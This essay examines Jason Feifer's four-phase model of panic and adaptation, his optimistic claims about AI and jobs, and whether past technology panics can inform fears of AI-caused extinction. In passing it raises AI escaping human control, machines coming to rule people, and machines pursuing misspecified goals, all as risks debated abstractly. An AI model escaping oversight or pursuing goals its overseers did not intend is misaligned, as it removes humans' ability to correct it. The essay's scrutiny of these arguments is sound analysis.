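# Jason Feifer's cycle of panic and adaptation, and whether it applies to fears about AI

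## Feifer, the Pessimists Archive and the four phases of change

Jason Feifer is the editor in chief of *Entrepreneur* magazine. In 2022 he published *Build for Tomorrow*, a book of career advice based on a claim about how people respond to change. First they panic, then they adapt, then they settle into a new normal, and finally they reach a point from which they wouldn't go back. The book supports this claim partly with old alarms about things that few people now fear, such as the phonograph and the teddy bear. Feifer has since applied the pattern to artificial intelligence, mostly to worries about jobs, business and creative work. Whether it fits AI depends on what the pattern claims and on the evidence for it, which Feifer drew from two quite different bodies of material.

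### Old newspapers and pandemic entrepreneurs

The historical material began with Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist who ran a Twitter feed called Pessimists Archive. He posted clippings from old newspapers in which people warned of the harm that things such as novels would do. Feifer, then an editor at the business magazine *Fast Company*, had also been wondering how every generation could be lazier than the one before it. He told the website Human Progress that he wrote to Anslow and the two made a podcast under the same name. The product-listing site Product Hunt lists the show's Walkman episode under September 2016. Anslow handled social media, while Feifer wrote, produced and hosted. Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising* put the audience at about 50,000 listeners an episode.

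Anslow and Feifer parted towards the end of 2020. Anslow wanted to go deeper into the archives, while Feifer wanted lessons for the present. Feifer had learned from an audience survey that people listened because the show made them feel more resilient about the future. Anslow kept the name and still writes the Pessimists Archive newsletter, with posts as recent as November 2026. Feifer kept the podcast, announced its new name, *Build For Tomorrow*, on 27 January 2021, and introduced another show in March 2023. He no longer hosts Pessimists Archive, though he expects people to still associate him with it. *Entrepreneur*'s biography of him now lists a podcast called *Problem Solvers* and a career speaking about adaptability.

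Feifer developed the four phases from conversations with founders and executives rather than from the clippings. "That came out of the pandemic," he told Human Progress when asked how he arrived at them. He talked to these people constantly during the shutdowns, and because everyone had faced the same change at the same time, he could compare what they did. He called this a "fascinating experiment" in *Accelerating adaption to change* (2023), an interview with Stand Together Trust, which had also funded his podcast. When he began describing the phases to clients and on other people's podcasts, people told him that this was exactly what was happening, which he took as a sign that he had found something.

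It was an experiment only in a loose sense, because Feifer offers interviews and anecdotes, with no systematic sample and no count of how many people got through each phase. He also draws his interviews from the people he meets as editor of *Entrepreneur*, many of whom have done very well. His own description casts doubt on the claim that everybody goes through all four phases, since he says that some adapted fast while others "fell very far behind", and he does not say whether the second group ever reached the last phase. The sequence is probably best read as an account of how change goes when it goes well. Feifer uses it in roughly that way. He told the Rotman School of Management that the advantage adaptable people have over others is faith that the last phase will come.

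### The phases one by one

Feifer argues that panic starts because losses are easier to see than gains. When people encounter something new, they first ask what it will replace. He ties this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and cites a study in which one group added toppings to a plain cheese pizza while a second group removed them from a pizza that had every topping. Everyone paid for what was on the final pizza. In both the United States and Italy, the second group ended up with more toppings and paid more. The study is about giving up toppings people already have, and Feifer himself extends it to fear of new machines. He thinks memory makes the panic worse, because the feelings attached to bad memories fade sooner than those attached to good ones, which makes the past seem better than it was.

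This dislike of loss turns into panic through a second step, which Feifer calls extrapolating the loss. People reason that because one thing has gone, another will go, and then another, until they are thoroughly disoriented. He recommends doing the same with the gains, by asking what we are doing differently because of the new thing, what skills or habits we are learning from it, and how we could put them to good use.

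In the adaptation phase, people begin to work with what is now available. Two fears get in the way. One is about the change itself, which looks all-encompassing and permanent, according to LeadershipNow's *Build for Tomorrow* (2022), a summary of the book. The other is that they won be no good at what comes next and will lose their standing. Feifer responds to the second fear by advising people to define themselves by the purpose of their work, not its output. He once thought of himself as a newspaper reporter, then as a magazine man, and each change of job left him wondering what he was. Now he says "I tell stories in my own voice", which doesn't tie him to any medium. This is sensible advice about identity, but it helps less with income, since a person can keep a purpose and lose the customers who paid for it.

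Feifer recommends countering fear of the unknown with a better sense of one's own ignorance. Warren Hatch, the chief executive of the forecasting company Good Judgment, once asked him for the earliest and latest years in which Gandhi could have been born. Feifer said he had no idea and guessed 1940 and 1955. Gandhi was born in 1869. Hatch was less interested in the error than in Feifer's choice of a range of only fifteen years when he claimed to know nothing. Feifer tells the story to reduce panic, but it is just as good a reason to doubt confident reassurance.

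In the new normal, routine returns. Feifer treats it as temporary and suggests that people keep asking what each habit or product is for. Because nothing is perfect, he judges the new arrangement by whether its problems are better than the old ones. The answer can be no, and when Human Progress suggested that some change is simply bad, Feifer agreed and said that people would have to judge case by case.

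In the last phase, "wouldn't go back," people have gained something so valuable that they would refuse to return to the time before it. Feifer's example is a wig shop in Baltimore. Its owner, Lena Fleminger, had always dismissed the idea of going appointment-only because she thought it would put customers off. The pandemic left her no choice, and both sales and customer satisfaction rose. Walk-in visitors seldom buy wigs, while those who do buy them, usually for religious or medical reasons, prefer to try them on in private. Feifer concludes that people should reconsider options they have already ruled out as impossible.

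Anyone who wants to bring other people to this point has to build what Feifer calls a bridge of familiarity. He says people dislike new things but like better versions of old ones. In his account, early manufacturers presented the car as a replacement for the horse, and the public, who were fond of their horses, threw rocks at it. Resistance eased when manufacturers began to present the car as a better horse. He points to the word "horsepower" and to models such as the Mustang and the Bronco. The models are weak evidence, since Ford introduced both in the 1960s, when very few buyers were replacing a horse. Electricity is perhaps a better example. Feifer says it met little resistance because it entered the home as a safer form of lighting than gas.

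### What Sousa predicted, and what Feifer makes of it

Feifer's most fully developed example is John Philip Sousa, the American bandmaster who wrote "The Stars and Stripes Forever". Feifer opens the first chapter of *Build for Tomorrow* with Sousa's story, as a reply to a music agent whose clients were furious at Spotify. When Sousa was growing up, people could hear music only if somebody played it. After the phonograph arrived, in Feifer's telling, Sousa reasoned that if a machine could play music at home, nobody would perform there, and so mothers would stop singing to their children. Sousa thought children, who imitate their mothers, would imitate the machine instead, and the country would raise a generation of "machine babies".

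The essay Feifer has in mind, Sousa's *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), does contain this chain. Sousa asks whether a mother with a phonograph will still croon her baby to sleep, and whether children who hear only phonographs will become "simply human phonographs". He also worries that the national throat will weaken and the national chest shrink, and imagines soldiers marching to war behind a huge phonograph mounted on an automobile. But the phrase "machine babies" is Feifer's, and Sousa wrote the lullaby passage as a series of questions. Feifer also says that Sousa expected machines to replace all performance. In fact, Sousa thought the amateur would vanish and leave "only the mechanical device and the professional executant", though he also feared for country bands and dance orchestras.

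Sousa's chain of reasoning also begins more soberly than the paraphrase suggests. He observed that families were buying fewer of the cheaper instruments. From this he inferred that children would lose interest in practice, that amateurs would eventually disappear, and that many music teachers would lose their living as a result. He admitted that personal interest swayed him and that the machines gave some pleasure, and he said that a copyright bill before Congress had prompted him to write. Companies could then legally record a composer's march and sell it nationwide without paying him.

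In *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, the musicologist Patrick Warfield (2009) puts this dispute at the centre. Sousa first made legal and moral arguments for royalties, then turned to the fate of the amateur because he thought the public would not care about those arguments. Warfield accepts that the worry may have been sincere, but finds that the main motive was financial, because Sousa sold sheet music to amateurs, who then bought tickets to his concerts. The bill he supported would have made the phonograph companies pay without restricting the phonograph itself. This is hard to reconcile with Feifer's statement that Sousa made it his mission to destroy the new technologies.

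Feifer has written elsewhere that Sousa "eventually" allowed his music to be recorded, as if he had changed his mind, but Sousa's band was making recordings before he wrote the essay. Warfield shows that the band had issued several hundred cylinders and discs by 1905, the year before the essay, and that Sousa had no legal power to stop other people from recording his marches. Sousa himself conducted for recordings only later, at three sessions in all.

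Feifer concludes from the story that new things join old ones rather than replace them. He sings lullabies to his children and also plays them music on Spotify. This is a fair answer to the lullaby passage, which was the weakest part of the argument, but it doesn't address who gets paid. An occupation can shrink even while households combine the old and the new. Feifer's own chapter mentions that many musicians fell into poverty in the late 1920s, when cinemas and radio stations turned to recorded sound.

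### Why the alarms recur

Two years before the pandemic, and so before the four phases, Feifer had already set out a theory of technology panics in the *Washington Post*. Feifer (2018), in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, gives three causes:

- People expect an innovation to replace whatever it touches. In the 1920s a Princeton dean complained that the car was eroding morals, because the young could now drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday. People went on driving to church, and to other places as well.
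- They mistake a new form for a new thing. An older generation sees the young texting instead of telephoning and fears that communication is dying, when only its form has changed.
- Established trades protect themselves. When umbrellas appeared in England in the mid-18th century, the drivers of horse-drawn cabs, who did their best business in the rain, mocked them as effeminate.

The protectionist case differs from the other two because the cab drivers may well have been right that umbrellas would cost them fares, and merely given a more respectable reason for complaining. Sousa did something similar.

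In later interviews, Feifer added that people never learn from past panics because they learn from personal experience, and an unfounded fear from a century ago seems like somebody else's mistake. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 paper, lends this some support, reporting that personal experience with a new technology makes people less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young.

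Feifer's 2018 claim was fairly modest. "Maybe these fears will turn out to be justified," he wrote of the alarm over screens and social media, but he added that such warnings had a poor record and that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted". This is a claim about a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases. That set is called the reference class, and people compare a new case with it to judge how the new case will turn out. Feifer's reference class consists of dozens of innovations that he describes as "now taken for granted". His four phases instead describe what people go through when something changes, and that description could be accurate even if the thing they panicked about did them harm.

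What people feared also matters. Some of Feifer's cases are moral panics, which are widespread alarm, out of proportion to the harm, that something new threatens a society's values or its young. The teddy bear is the clearest example. In 1907 a preacher in Michigan warned that girls who played with bears would put aside their dolls and never develop a maternal instinct, and some schools banned the toy. A second kind of fear is for livelihoods, as with the cab driver and the music teacher, who can name the income they stand to lose. A third is fear of catastrophe, in which a technology kills people on a vast scale or does other irreversible damage. For advanced AI, this fear extends to human extinction. Strong language does not show which kind of fear someone has. The Michigan preacher spoke of the downfall of humanity, but his fear was a moral one because he expected the downfall to come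 from the way girls played.

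## How Feifer applies the pattern to AI

*Build for Tomorrow* came out shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its opening chapter mentions AI only once, in a list of present-day worries. Feifer writes that people now fear AI as "a dangerous replacement for human work", just as they feared the phonograph in the early 1900s. In the same chapter, he tells readers that although they may feel like guinea pigs, somebody before them has already dealt with what they are facing. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's review of the book, *How to Stop Panicking and Embrace the Future*, quotes a blunter line: "The future is not optional." Feifer has relied on both ideas since he began talking about AI in 2023.

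The guinea pig comparison came up again when Ben Angel interviewed Feifer for his podcast, Beyond Unstoppable, in an episode posted in January 2024 but evidently recorded the year before. Angel said he felt that people were the guinea pigs in an AI experiment, and Feifer answered that they always are. He said the telegraph was an experiment on the public too, since information had never before travelled faster than a horse. He doesn't think "this time is different", though he said people can tell themselves it is. When Angel asked whether AI was moving faster than the Industrial Revolution had, Feifer agreed, but said that speed is relative to what people are used to. For someone who had only ever heard live music, he argued, a first phonograph was at least as radical as a first look at ChatGPT. He may be right about how alarmed people feel, but his point helps less with the practical side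 of adjusting, because learning a new occupation takes years whatever the pace feels like.

### Breaking what is already broken

Feifer's favourite AI story is about a law firm. He told it in TriNet's *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* (2023), an interview in front of an audience, and was still telling it three years later. The firm had hired him to speak at its lawyers' retreat in San Francisco, and almost every question afterwards was about ChatGPT. The lawyers would not say it aloud, but the chief executive told him that ChatGPT would shrink their bills, because they charge by the hour and it would make legal motions quicker to write.

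Feifer replied, "Fantastic!" He argued that everybody hates hourly billing, and that it survives because no firm has had a reason to be the first to drop it, which AI now provides. The chief executive agreed, and had just hired an AI expert. Feifer generalizes that people often keep broken things in their business that they would get rid of at home. He expects AI to make those things unusable, and says whoever moves first can build a replacement that suits present needs.

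He also applies the rule to education. Friends in academia complained to him that students were using ChatGPT to write their papers, so teachers could no longer tell what they had absorbed. Feifer said essays had always been a terrible way to find out. Angel asked him about CNET, a technology news site that had laid off writers after a much-criticised trial of AI. Feifer answered that most publications rewrite whatever draws traffic on other sites, and that this system was broken too.

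The rule fits hourly billing best, because Feifer can say who dislikes it and why it has lasted. By contrast, he only asserts that essays were a bad test. He also treats them purely as a test, but students write essays partly to learn how to put an argument together. A better exam would tell teachers more about what students know, but it wouldn't give students that practice.

### Where the freed labour goes

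Feifer thinks lawyers can work faster without some of them becoming surplus. On Beyond Unstoppable, he gave the example of a client who paid an attorney $10,000 a month and now pays $5,000 because the work takes half the time. This hurts the attorney only "if the attorney thinks of things as fixed". Many people cannot afford a lawyer at the old price, and if the firm starts serving them, it could earn as much as before, or more.

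To break even, though, the firm would have to sell about twice as much work, and to people with less money. Feifer also told TriNet that AI might one day let individuals file a motion without hiring a lawyer, which he called amazing. But these are the same people whose work he expects to fill the lawyers' spare hours.

His second example comes from AppFolio, which makes software for property managers. When a lift breaks down, a manager has to work out which residents it affects and write to them all, perhaps in several languages. AppFolio had built an AI tool to do all of this at once. Its surveys found that managers often hated data entry and liked dealing with people most. Feifer expects them to spend the time they save with residents, who will then be happier, stay longer and perhaps pay more rent. He presents this as good for both the business and its staff. This was still a hope when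 he described it, and an owner could equally use the time saved to give each manager more buildings.

Feifer moves from single firms to the whole economy by citing the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine takes over is permanently lost to workers. He says immigrants take jobs but also create them by buying things, and that technology works in the same way. If AI makes booking travel more efficient, travel gets cheaper, more people go, and the industry needs more workers to look after them. When machines took over farm work, people had more time and spent their money differently, and a leisure economy grew to serve them. He says nobody looking at an early tractor could have imagined that it would lead to professional baseball. He argues that if machines destroyed more jobs than they created, we would all have been out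 of work since the Industrial Revolution.

Feifer is right that automating one job doesn't mean there will permanently be one fewer job. But pointing out the fallacy rebuts only one argument for lasting unemployment. It doesn't show that new jobs will come soon, pay as well, or go to the people who lost the old ones. The comparison with immigrants is also imperfect, since software doesn't spend wages. The extra spending has to come from customers who pay less or owners who earn more, and it creates jobs only if people can do the work it generates better or more cheaply than AI can. Feifer says that we will always live in a world "that values humans", but he doesn't really argue for that last condition.

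Feifer concedes that new jobs may not appear as quickly as AI displaces old ones. In a 2024 podcast interview, he said AI might displace ten jobs today without ten new ones appearing tomorrow, though they would appear eventually, according to Everyday AI's newsletter summary, *Entrepreneur magazine editor shares keys to AI innovation*.

Feifer also tells of hand knitters, many of whom lost their work in the Industrial Revolution when machines took over the knitting of socks and other plain goods. A knitting historian told him that many new designs followed. To compete with the machines, people who had spent all day making the same thing began to invent, and their designs became regional styles such as the Fair Isle sweater. "What we ended up with was better," Feifer told TriNet. That is plausible as a claim about knitwear, but he gives no figures for what a worker facing AI would most want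 to know: how many of the displaced knitters made a living from the new styles, and how long that took.

### AI as a microwave oven

Feifer is optimistic about AI, but he thinks people expect too much of it. He compares it to a microwave oven, which would have astonished anyone a hundred years ago but nobody uses to cook a gourmet meal. People learned what to use a microwave for by trying things, and he thinks they will have to do the same with AI. In 2023 he thought it entirely possible that most current predictions about AI would prove wrong within ten to twenty years, because the technology would turn out to be for something else. His comparison was the metaverse, the virtual world that everyone was supposedly about to enter through large goggles. He guessed that the goggles would end up being used for training and some kinds of remote work.

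He also thinks the trial is happening in a useful order. He told TriNet, borrowing an idea from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, that expensive technologies such as the computer used to start with government and work their way down to the public. ChatGPT went to the public first, with small companies next, then large ones with their committees and compliance rules, and finally government. Ordinary users therefore find the faults early, including hallucinations, which are false statements that chatbots present as fact.

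Feifer allows for the fact that trial and error is riskier where mistakes do more harm. He wants lawyers to be excited about AI "but not cavalier", because people's lives and businesses are at stake, and he said in 2023 that he would not let ChatGPT make financial decisions for him. He expected the industries with the lowest stakes to adopt AI first.

This is good advice for a business owner under pressure to buy every new AI product, but the analogy is weaker as a forecast. A microwave does much the same things from year to year, so what people learn about it stays true. AI models have improved greatly since Feifer first made the comparison, and a task that one model failed at may be easy for its successor.

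### Why he thinks it is too late to stop AI

Feifer's case against trying to stop AI starts with the bubonic plague. In March 2020, he wondered whether anything good could come of the pandemic and decided to look at the worst precedent he could think of. He called Andrew Rabin, a medieval scholar at the University of Louisville, who told him that some tremendous things had come out of the plague of the 1300s. In Feifer's telling, it killed more than 60% of Europe's population and left the lords with too few serfs to work their land. Several lords would now compete for the same serf, who could demand pay or leave for the city. Feifer traces the employment contract to this moment. That oversimplifies the history, since people already worked for wages before the plague, but the survivors did gain bargaining power.

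He then asked whether anyone in the room would want 60% of Europe to die for that, and answered, "No. But it happened." He said people spend far too much time debating whether something should happen when it already has, and he thinks we are in that position with AI.

The plague is a strange precedent for AI. It helped workers by making labour scarce, whereas a machine that does workers' tasks makes labour less scarce and would tend to weaken their position. People in the 1300s also couldn't choose whether the plague came. ChatGPT has already been released, but companies still decide whether to build each more powerful model, and governments can still set conditions.

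Feifer's practical argument is stronger. Congress could pass a law to halt AI, he told TriNet, but that would stop development only in America and leave it to other nations. On Beyond Unstoppable he named China, which he expects to use AI to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance system. This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an agreement that includes China. Feifer briefly dismisses that possibility, saying that no elected official could come up with a way to halt AI around the world.

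Feifer thinks the law should require people to say when AI has produced something, and that nobody should have free rein. But he distrusts the idea that regulation is a solution in itself, especially when it comes from a Congress whose members, he says, can barely explain the internet. He asked Angel why its members should be smarter than Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Shortly afterwards, Angel pointed out that Altman was among the creators of AI who were themselves giving warnings.

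In the same conversation, Feifer quoted the MIT economist David Autor, who had told him that "we get the future that we work towards" and that AI is plastic, meaning people can mould it. Feifer takes this as a reason to get involved with the technology and stop wishing it away. But if people can still mould AI, it is not too late for at least some of the debate about what should happen.

### What had changed by summer 2026

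At the time of the 2026 World Cup, Feifer used a new phrase for AI in Paychex's *Entrepreneur's Jason Feifer*. He told the host, Gene Marks, that AI is "normal technology" and not "a weird alien force" that will change everything about our lives. Scholars have argued more fully that AI is normal technology, but Feifer's version rests mainly on how busy people are. He described a company called Fetch, whose founder could not understand why staff were so slow to take up AI. They told him they were too busy doing their jobs, so he released everyone from normal duties for four days and challenged them to learn an AI tool and use it. Feifer called the results "absolutely transformative". The story supports his explanation for slow adoption, but it also suggests that an employer can speed up adoption considerably by giving up four days of normal work.

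Feifer also sounded calmer about jobs. In 2023, when a poll of TriNet's online audience showed some concern that AI would eliminate creative work, he said there should be concern. In 2026 he said, "I don't worry about the loss of jobs." The change is mostly in tone, since he had already told Angel he had full confidence in a better outcome for everybody.

His examples have changed more. In 2023 he talked about illustrating his newsletter with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, and pointed out that this took no work from illustrators because he could never have afforded one. His 2026 example did involve a lost job. A woman he had met on a plane had replaced her social media manager with AI. Feifer wondered whether she had eliminated a role or just got rid of a poor employee, and added that the job hadn't existed fifteen years earlier. Both remarks may be fair, but neither addresses what happened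 to the manager.

Feifer brought up the microwave, the lump of labour and the law firm again when he spoke to Paychex, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. He still described the change as something to come, saying "AI is going to break something that is already broken," and he named no firm that had given up hourly billing.

Feifer also took an interest in the reaction against AI. He said the property website Redfin set out to remove estate agents from buying and selling houses, but then grew by hiring many of them, because people wanted a trusted human involved in the largest transaction of their lives. Asked what business he would start with $10 million, Feifer said he would look for a similar opportunity and leave AI itself to other investors.

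### How far the claim reaches

Feifer expects the change to produce winners and losers, and he speaks of the "terrible individual disruption" of losing a job. He thinks society will have to find the weakest parts of the economy and strengthen them. He leaves questions of copyright to lawyers and questions of data privacy to specialists. When Angel asked where the new jobs would come from, Feifer said that neither he nor anyone else could tell the future. In *Why Entrepreneurs Need to Adapt and Utilize the Power of AI*, Angel listed this answer among the main lessons of the interview. Feifer is unsure only about which jobs will appear, and he remains confident that enough of them will.

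Feifer advises workers to find the part of themselves that a machine can't replace, as he did when he began to call himself a storyteller. He admits that he says this "from a place of privilege", though he thinks people at all levels of the economy can do something similar. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's reviewer likewise thought the book's career advice seemed less useful to someone on a construction site or in a warehouse.

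All of this concerns work, business, education and creativity. Feifer came closest to discussing catastrophic AI risk when Angel brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google and begun to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Feifer replied that he didn't see AI in binary terms, and repeated that it was too late to debate whether it should happen. He discussed the motives of those giving warnings only later, after Angel said that AI experts were calling for regulation. He said that with every technology, somebody who helped to create it has a change of heart, and the media and Congress give that person more attention than anyone else. He accused Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology of making a lot of money from people's fear of technology. He also cited the economists' parable of Baptists and bootleggers, in which sincere believers campaigned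 for Prohibition while bootleggers expected to profit from it. He said some large AI companies would similarly gain from rules that shut out smaller rivals.

Some people who warn about AI may well have such motives, and people who sell AI have motives too. A motive is a reason to check a warning, but the warning can still be true.

Angel then suggested that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was partly a distraction from the social changes that would come first. Feifer said "Yeah" and went back to jobs and human adaptability. He does not seem to have said publicly whether advanced AI could cause human extinction or escape human control. He made his remark about "this time is different" while talking about the telegraph, and he called AI normal while explaining why busy offices are slow to use it, so it would be a stretch to apply either remark to those fears.

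## The objection that past panics are a poor guide to AI risk

Feifer has not used the history of panics to answer fears of extinction, but others have. In *AI Will Save the World*, which includes a section headed "Will AI kill us all?", Andreessen (2023) argued that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, and he thanked Pessimists Archive for documenting the pattern. The AI researcher Andrew Ng praised the archive in a Twitter post that it now displays among its endorsements. He wondered whether warnings about human extinction would join its clippings once the alarm had died down. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, shared a comparison of AI with coffee, which people also once feared.

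According to the show notes for Cal Fussman's *Jason Feifer*, a podcast interview from July 2023, Feifer calms the public's fears about AI with stories of past panics, while Fussman wonders whether we are taking baby steps towards the end of humanity. Stories about phonographs don't reach Fussman's question unless something like this argument connects them:

1. New technologies have repeatedly set off warnings of ruin.
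2. Those warnings turned out to be false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity are of the same kind.
4. So they are probably false or greatly exaggerated too.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third line. The Michigan preacher feared for girls' characters, and Sousa feared for musicians' royalties. We can learn little from either case about a fear of extinction, unless all these fears share a cause unrelated to real danger.

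Andreessen doesn't rely only on the history of past panics. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern. He also argues directly that AI is not killer software that will spring to life, and that people own and control it like any other technology. The history adds little to his case whether or not he is right about control.

### Alexander on the coffee argument

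In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to find an interpretation of the coffee comparison that made sense. He had seen the same argument many times, usually about overpopulation or global cooling, and he called the coffee version the "coffeepocalypse".

The argument from past panics obviously fails as a proof. Alexander compares it to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish too. He then considers whether it is an existence proof, which would show only that worried people can be mistaken. That would refute someone absolutely certain of disaster, but few people are. He admits that his own side argues this way too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard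 worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this story as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, but he concedes that it has much the same form as the story about coffee.

A base rate would be better than a single story, and Alexander considers two possible ones. The first is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. The second is that the world never ends, but the prophets of overpopulation didn't say that everybody would die, and mass deaths have happened.

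This is too quick, because anyone can keep to technologies, as Feifer did in 2018, even if other people have used bad examples. The problem with his base rate is that a record without disasters proves little about the risk of a rare one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook formula for such cases, *n* trials without a disaster leave a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will bring one. Fifty innovations without a catastrophe would leave a chance of about 2% for the fifty-first, which would be frightening as a chance of human extinction. Using the formula also assumes that AI is the same sort of case as the earlier innovations, which is the point in dispute.

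Other reference classes lead to different estimates of AI risk. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compared several ways of choosing and combining them. The resulting estimates of the chance that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the classes did not support the view that doom is more likely than not, but they did give grounds for concern.

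Alexander also considers whether the coffee story is a reminder of the rule of thumb that most alarms come to nothing. He replies that anyone who relies on this rule has to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He suspects that nobody has counted them and that doing so may be impossible. His own examples are as hand-picked as any set of clippings, but he needs them only to show that the rule isn't obvious.

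Finally, he suggests that coffee is one small piece of evidence among many. He accepts that small pieces can make a good case, but gives almost no weight to a piece that an advocate went looking for. If a hundred factors matter in a war, a supporter of either side will always find one that favours their side.

Coffee is a poor example of an unfounded panic. Rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

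### What a panic is worth as evidence

Pessimists Archive collects hysteria and moral panic, so an early, correct warning that cigarettes kill would not belong in it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some kinds of cases are more likely than others to be collected or observed. It rules out using the clippings to estimate how often alarms are false.

Past panics may still show that people say the same things whatever they are alarmed about. A reader of Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with a complaint about the young that is often attributed to Plato, though other readers pointed out that the quotation is fake. The reader argued that if nobody can tell an ancient complaint from a modern one, perhaps elders complain whatever the young are like, and we need proper measurements instead. On this view, we can learn something about people from a panic over a new technology,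 but almost nothing about the technology itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that people panic over 95% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. That makes 95 panics over dangerous technologies and 810 over harmless ones. Someone who knows only that a technology caused a panic should put the chance that it is dangerous at 95 in 905, or about 10.5%, compared with 10% before the panic.

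The panic has raised the estimated chance of danger only from 10% to about 10.5%, so Feifer is right to advise people not to be ruled by it. But the 810 foolish alarms are no reason to lower the estimate either. To conclude that AI is probably safe, one would have to start with a low estimate based on facts about AI.

Panic about a technology would be reassuring only if harmless technologies attracted more panic than dangerous ones. One of Alexander's readers argued roughly this, saying that big events usually arrive unpredicted, so predictions of doom should make us think doom less likely. Tobacco and leaded petrol fit the idea, but two examples can't replace the count Alexander asked for.

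Feifer learned from a bad guess at Gandhi's birth year to widen his range when he doesn't know something. He told Human Progress that he should have answered 1600 to 1980. Warren Hatch, who had posed the question, also warned him that people base one decision on something they don't know, then base the next decision on the first, until they are far out on a "statistical limb".

Feifer is also cautious about technological forecasts. He was the guest on FUTUREPROOF.'s *Why We Always Get the Future Wrong*, and on The Matt Sky Podcast he discussed how people mispredict the future by assuming things will stay the same when whole industries may change or disappear.

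But uncertainty about AI widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions. Someone who cannot say what AI will be used for in twenty years cannot rule out a very bad outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Feifer telling Angel he was fully confident of a better one. He could answer that he is confident in people's ability to adapt and is not forecasting what the technology will do. That position is coherent for jobs, but it holds for a catastrophe only if enough people survive to adapt.

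### Heeded warnings and survivors

Some warnings look foolish only because people acted on them. Alexander's readers mentioned the ozone layer and Y2K, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people expected to cause havoc at the start of 2000. Both now appear in lists of scares that came to nothing, although governments had restricted the chemicals destroying ozone and companies had spent heavily to fix their software.

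This defence could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs testing against cases where people took no precautions. One reader offered such a case from Y2K, estimating that about half of small businesses had made no preparations. In 1999 that seemed to guarantee serious damage, yet those businesses had little trouble. Another reader suggested that suppliers had already fixed the software those businesses used. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say how much the precautions achieved.

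Humanity's survival is also weak evidence that past dangers were small. Extinction would have left no one to examine the record, so anyone who examines it will find that humanity survived, however great the danger was.

Feifer wanted to call his book *You Come From the Future*. He explained to Human Progress that we are the future earlier generations feared, yet we don't think we are bad, so new things are not bad just because they are new. His argument is a reasonable reply to a moral panic, although people judge a change partly by standards the change helped to form. It doesn't answer a fear of extinction, because it depends on people surviving to judge the change.

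People survive smaller disasters, and scientists can sometimes extrapolate from them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate how often enormous asteroids hit from records of thousands of small impacts. They think this works because asteroids are a purely physical system. They argue that extinction caused by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no reference class can give its probability. They direct this argument at people who estimate the probability of extinction, but it applies equally to anyone who finds past panics, such as the one over the phonograph, reassuring about AI.

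### Warnings from the people who build AI

Many of the people alarmed about AI helped build it, unlike the musicians who feared the phonograph or the cab drivers who feared the umbrella. One of Alexander's readers accepted that prominent people who know little about a subject often start moral panics, but thought this didn't explain the alarm of researchers such as Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The reader saw a closer precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists warned that nuclear weapons might lead to human extinction.

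In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes that month's alarm as the latest in a series that has recurred at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Sinha attributes both the panic and the utopian hype about AI to bad metaphors. Bad metaphors may explain the language, but a warning can also recur because nobody has dealt with its cause.

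Feifer's suspicion of people who gain from warnings applies more to a company that advertises the power of its product than to an employee who resigns. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI researchers may overestimate the danger even if they are all honest, because people often enter the field believing that AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief.

The Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuasion, but few changed their minds. The experts' alarm is better evidence than a preacher's alarm in a past panic, but it doesn't settle how large the risk is.

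Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, is the best historical case for doubting warnings from the people who build a technology. Pessimists Archive told his story in an article that Freethink reprinted as *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. In a 1949 essay drafted for the *New York Times*, Wiener predicted mass unemployment and warned that machines would do what we asked even if we should have asked for something else. In a speech ten years later, he acknowledged that machines hadn't come to rule over people, as the writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s, but said they had since advanced so quickly that things were different now. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine "is not a genie" and produces only what people put into it. The article ends by drily comparing today's claims that AI is different with Wiener's.

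Wiener's case shows that an expert can warn of this danger many decades before any catastrophe, if one ever comes. But he said the danger would grow as machines operated at a higher level, and the machines of 1960 were still very limited. That they did not take over is poor evidence about much more capable machines.

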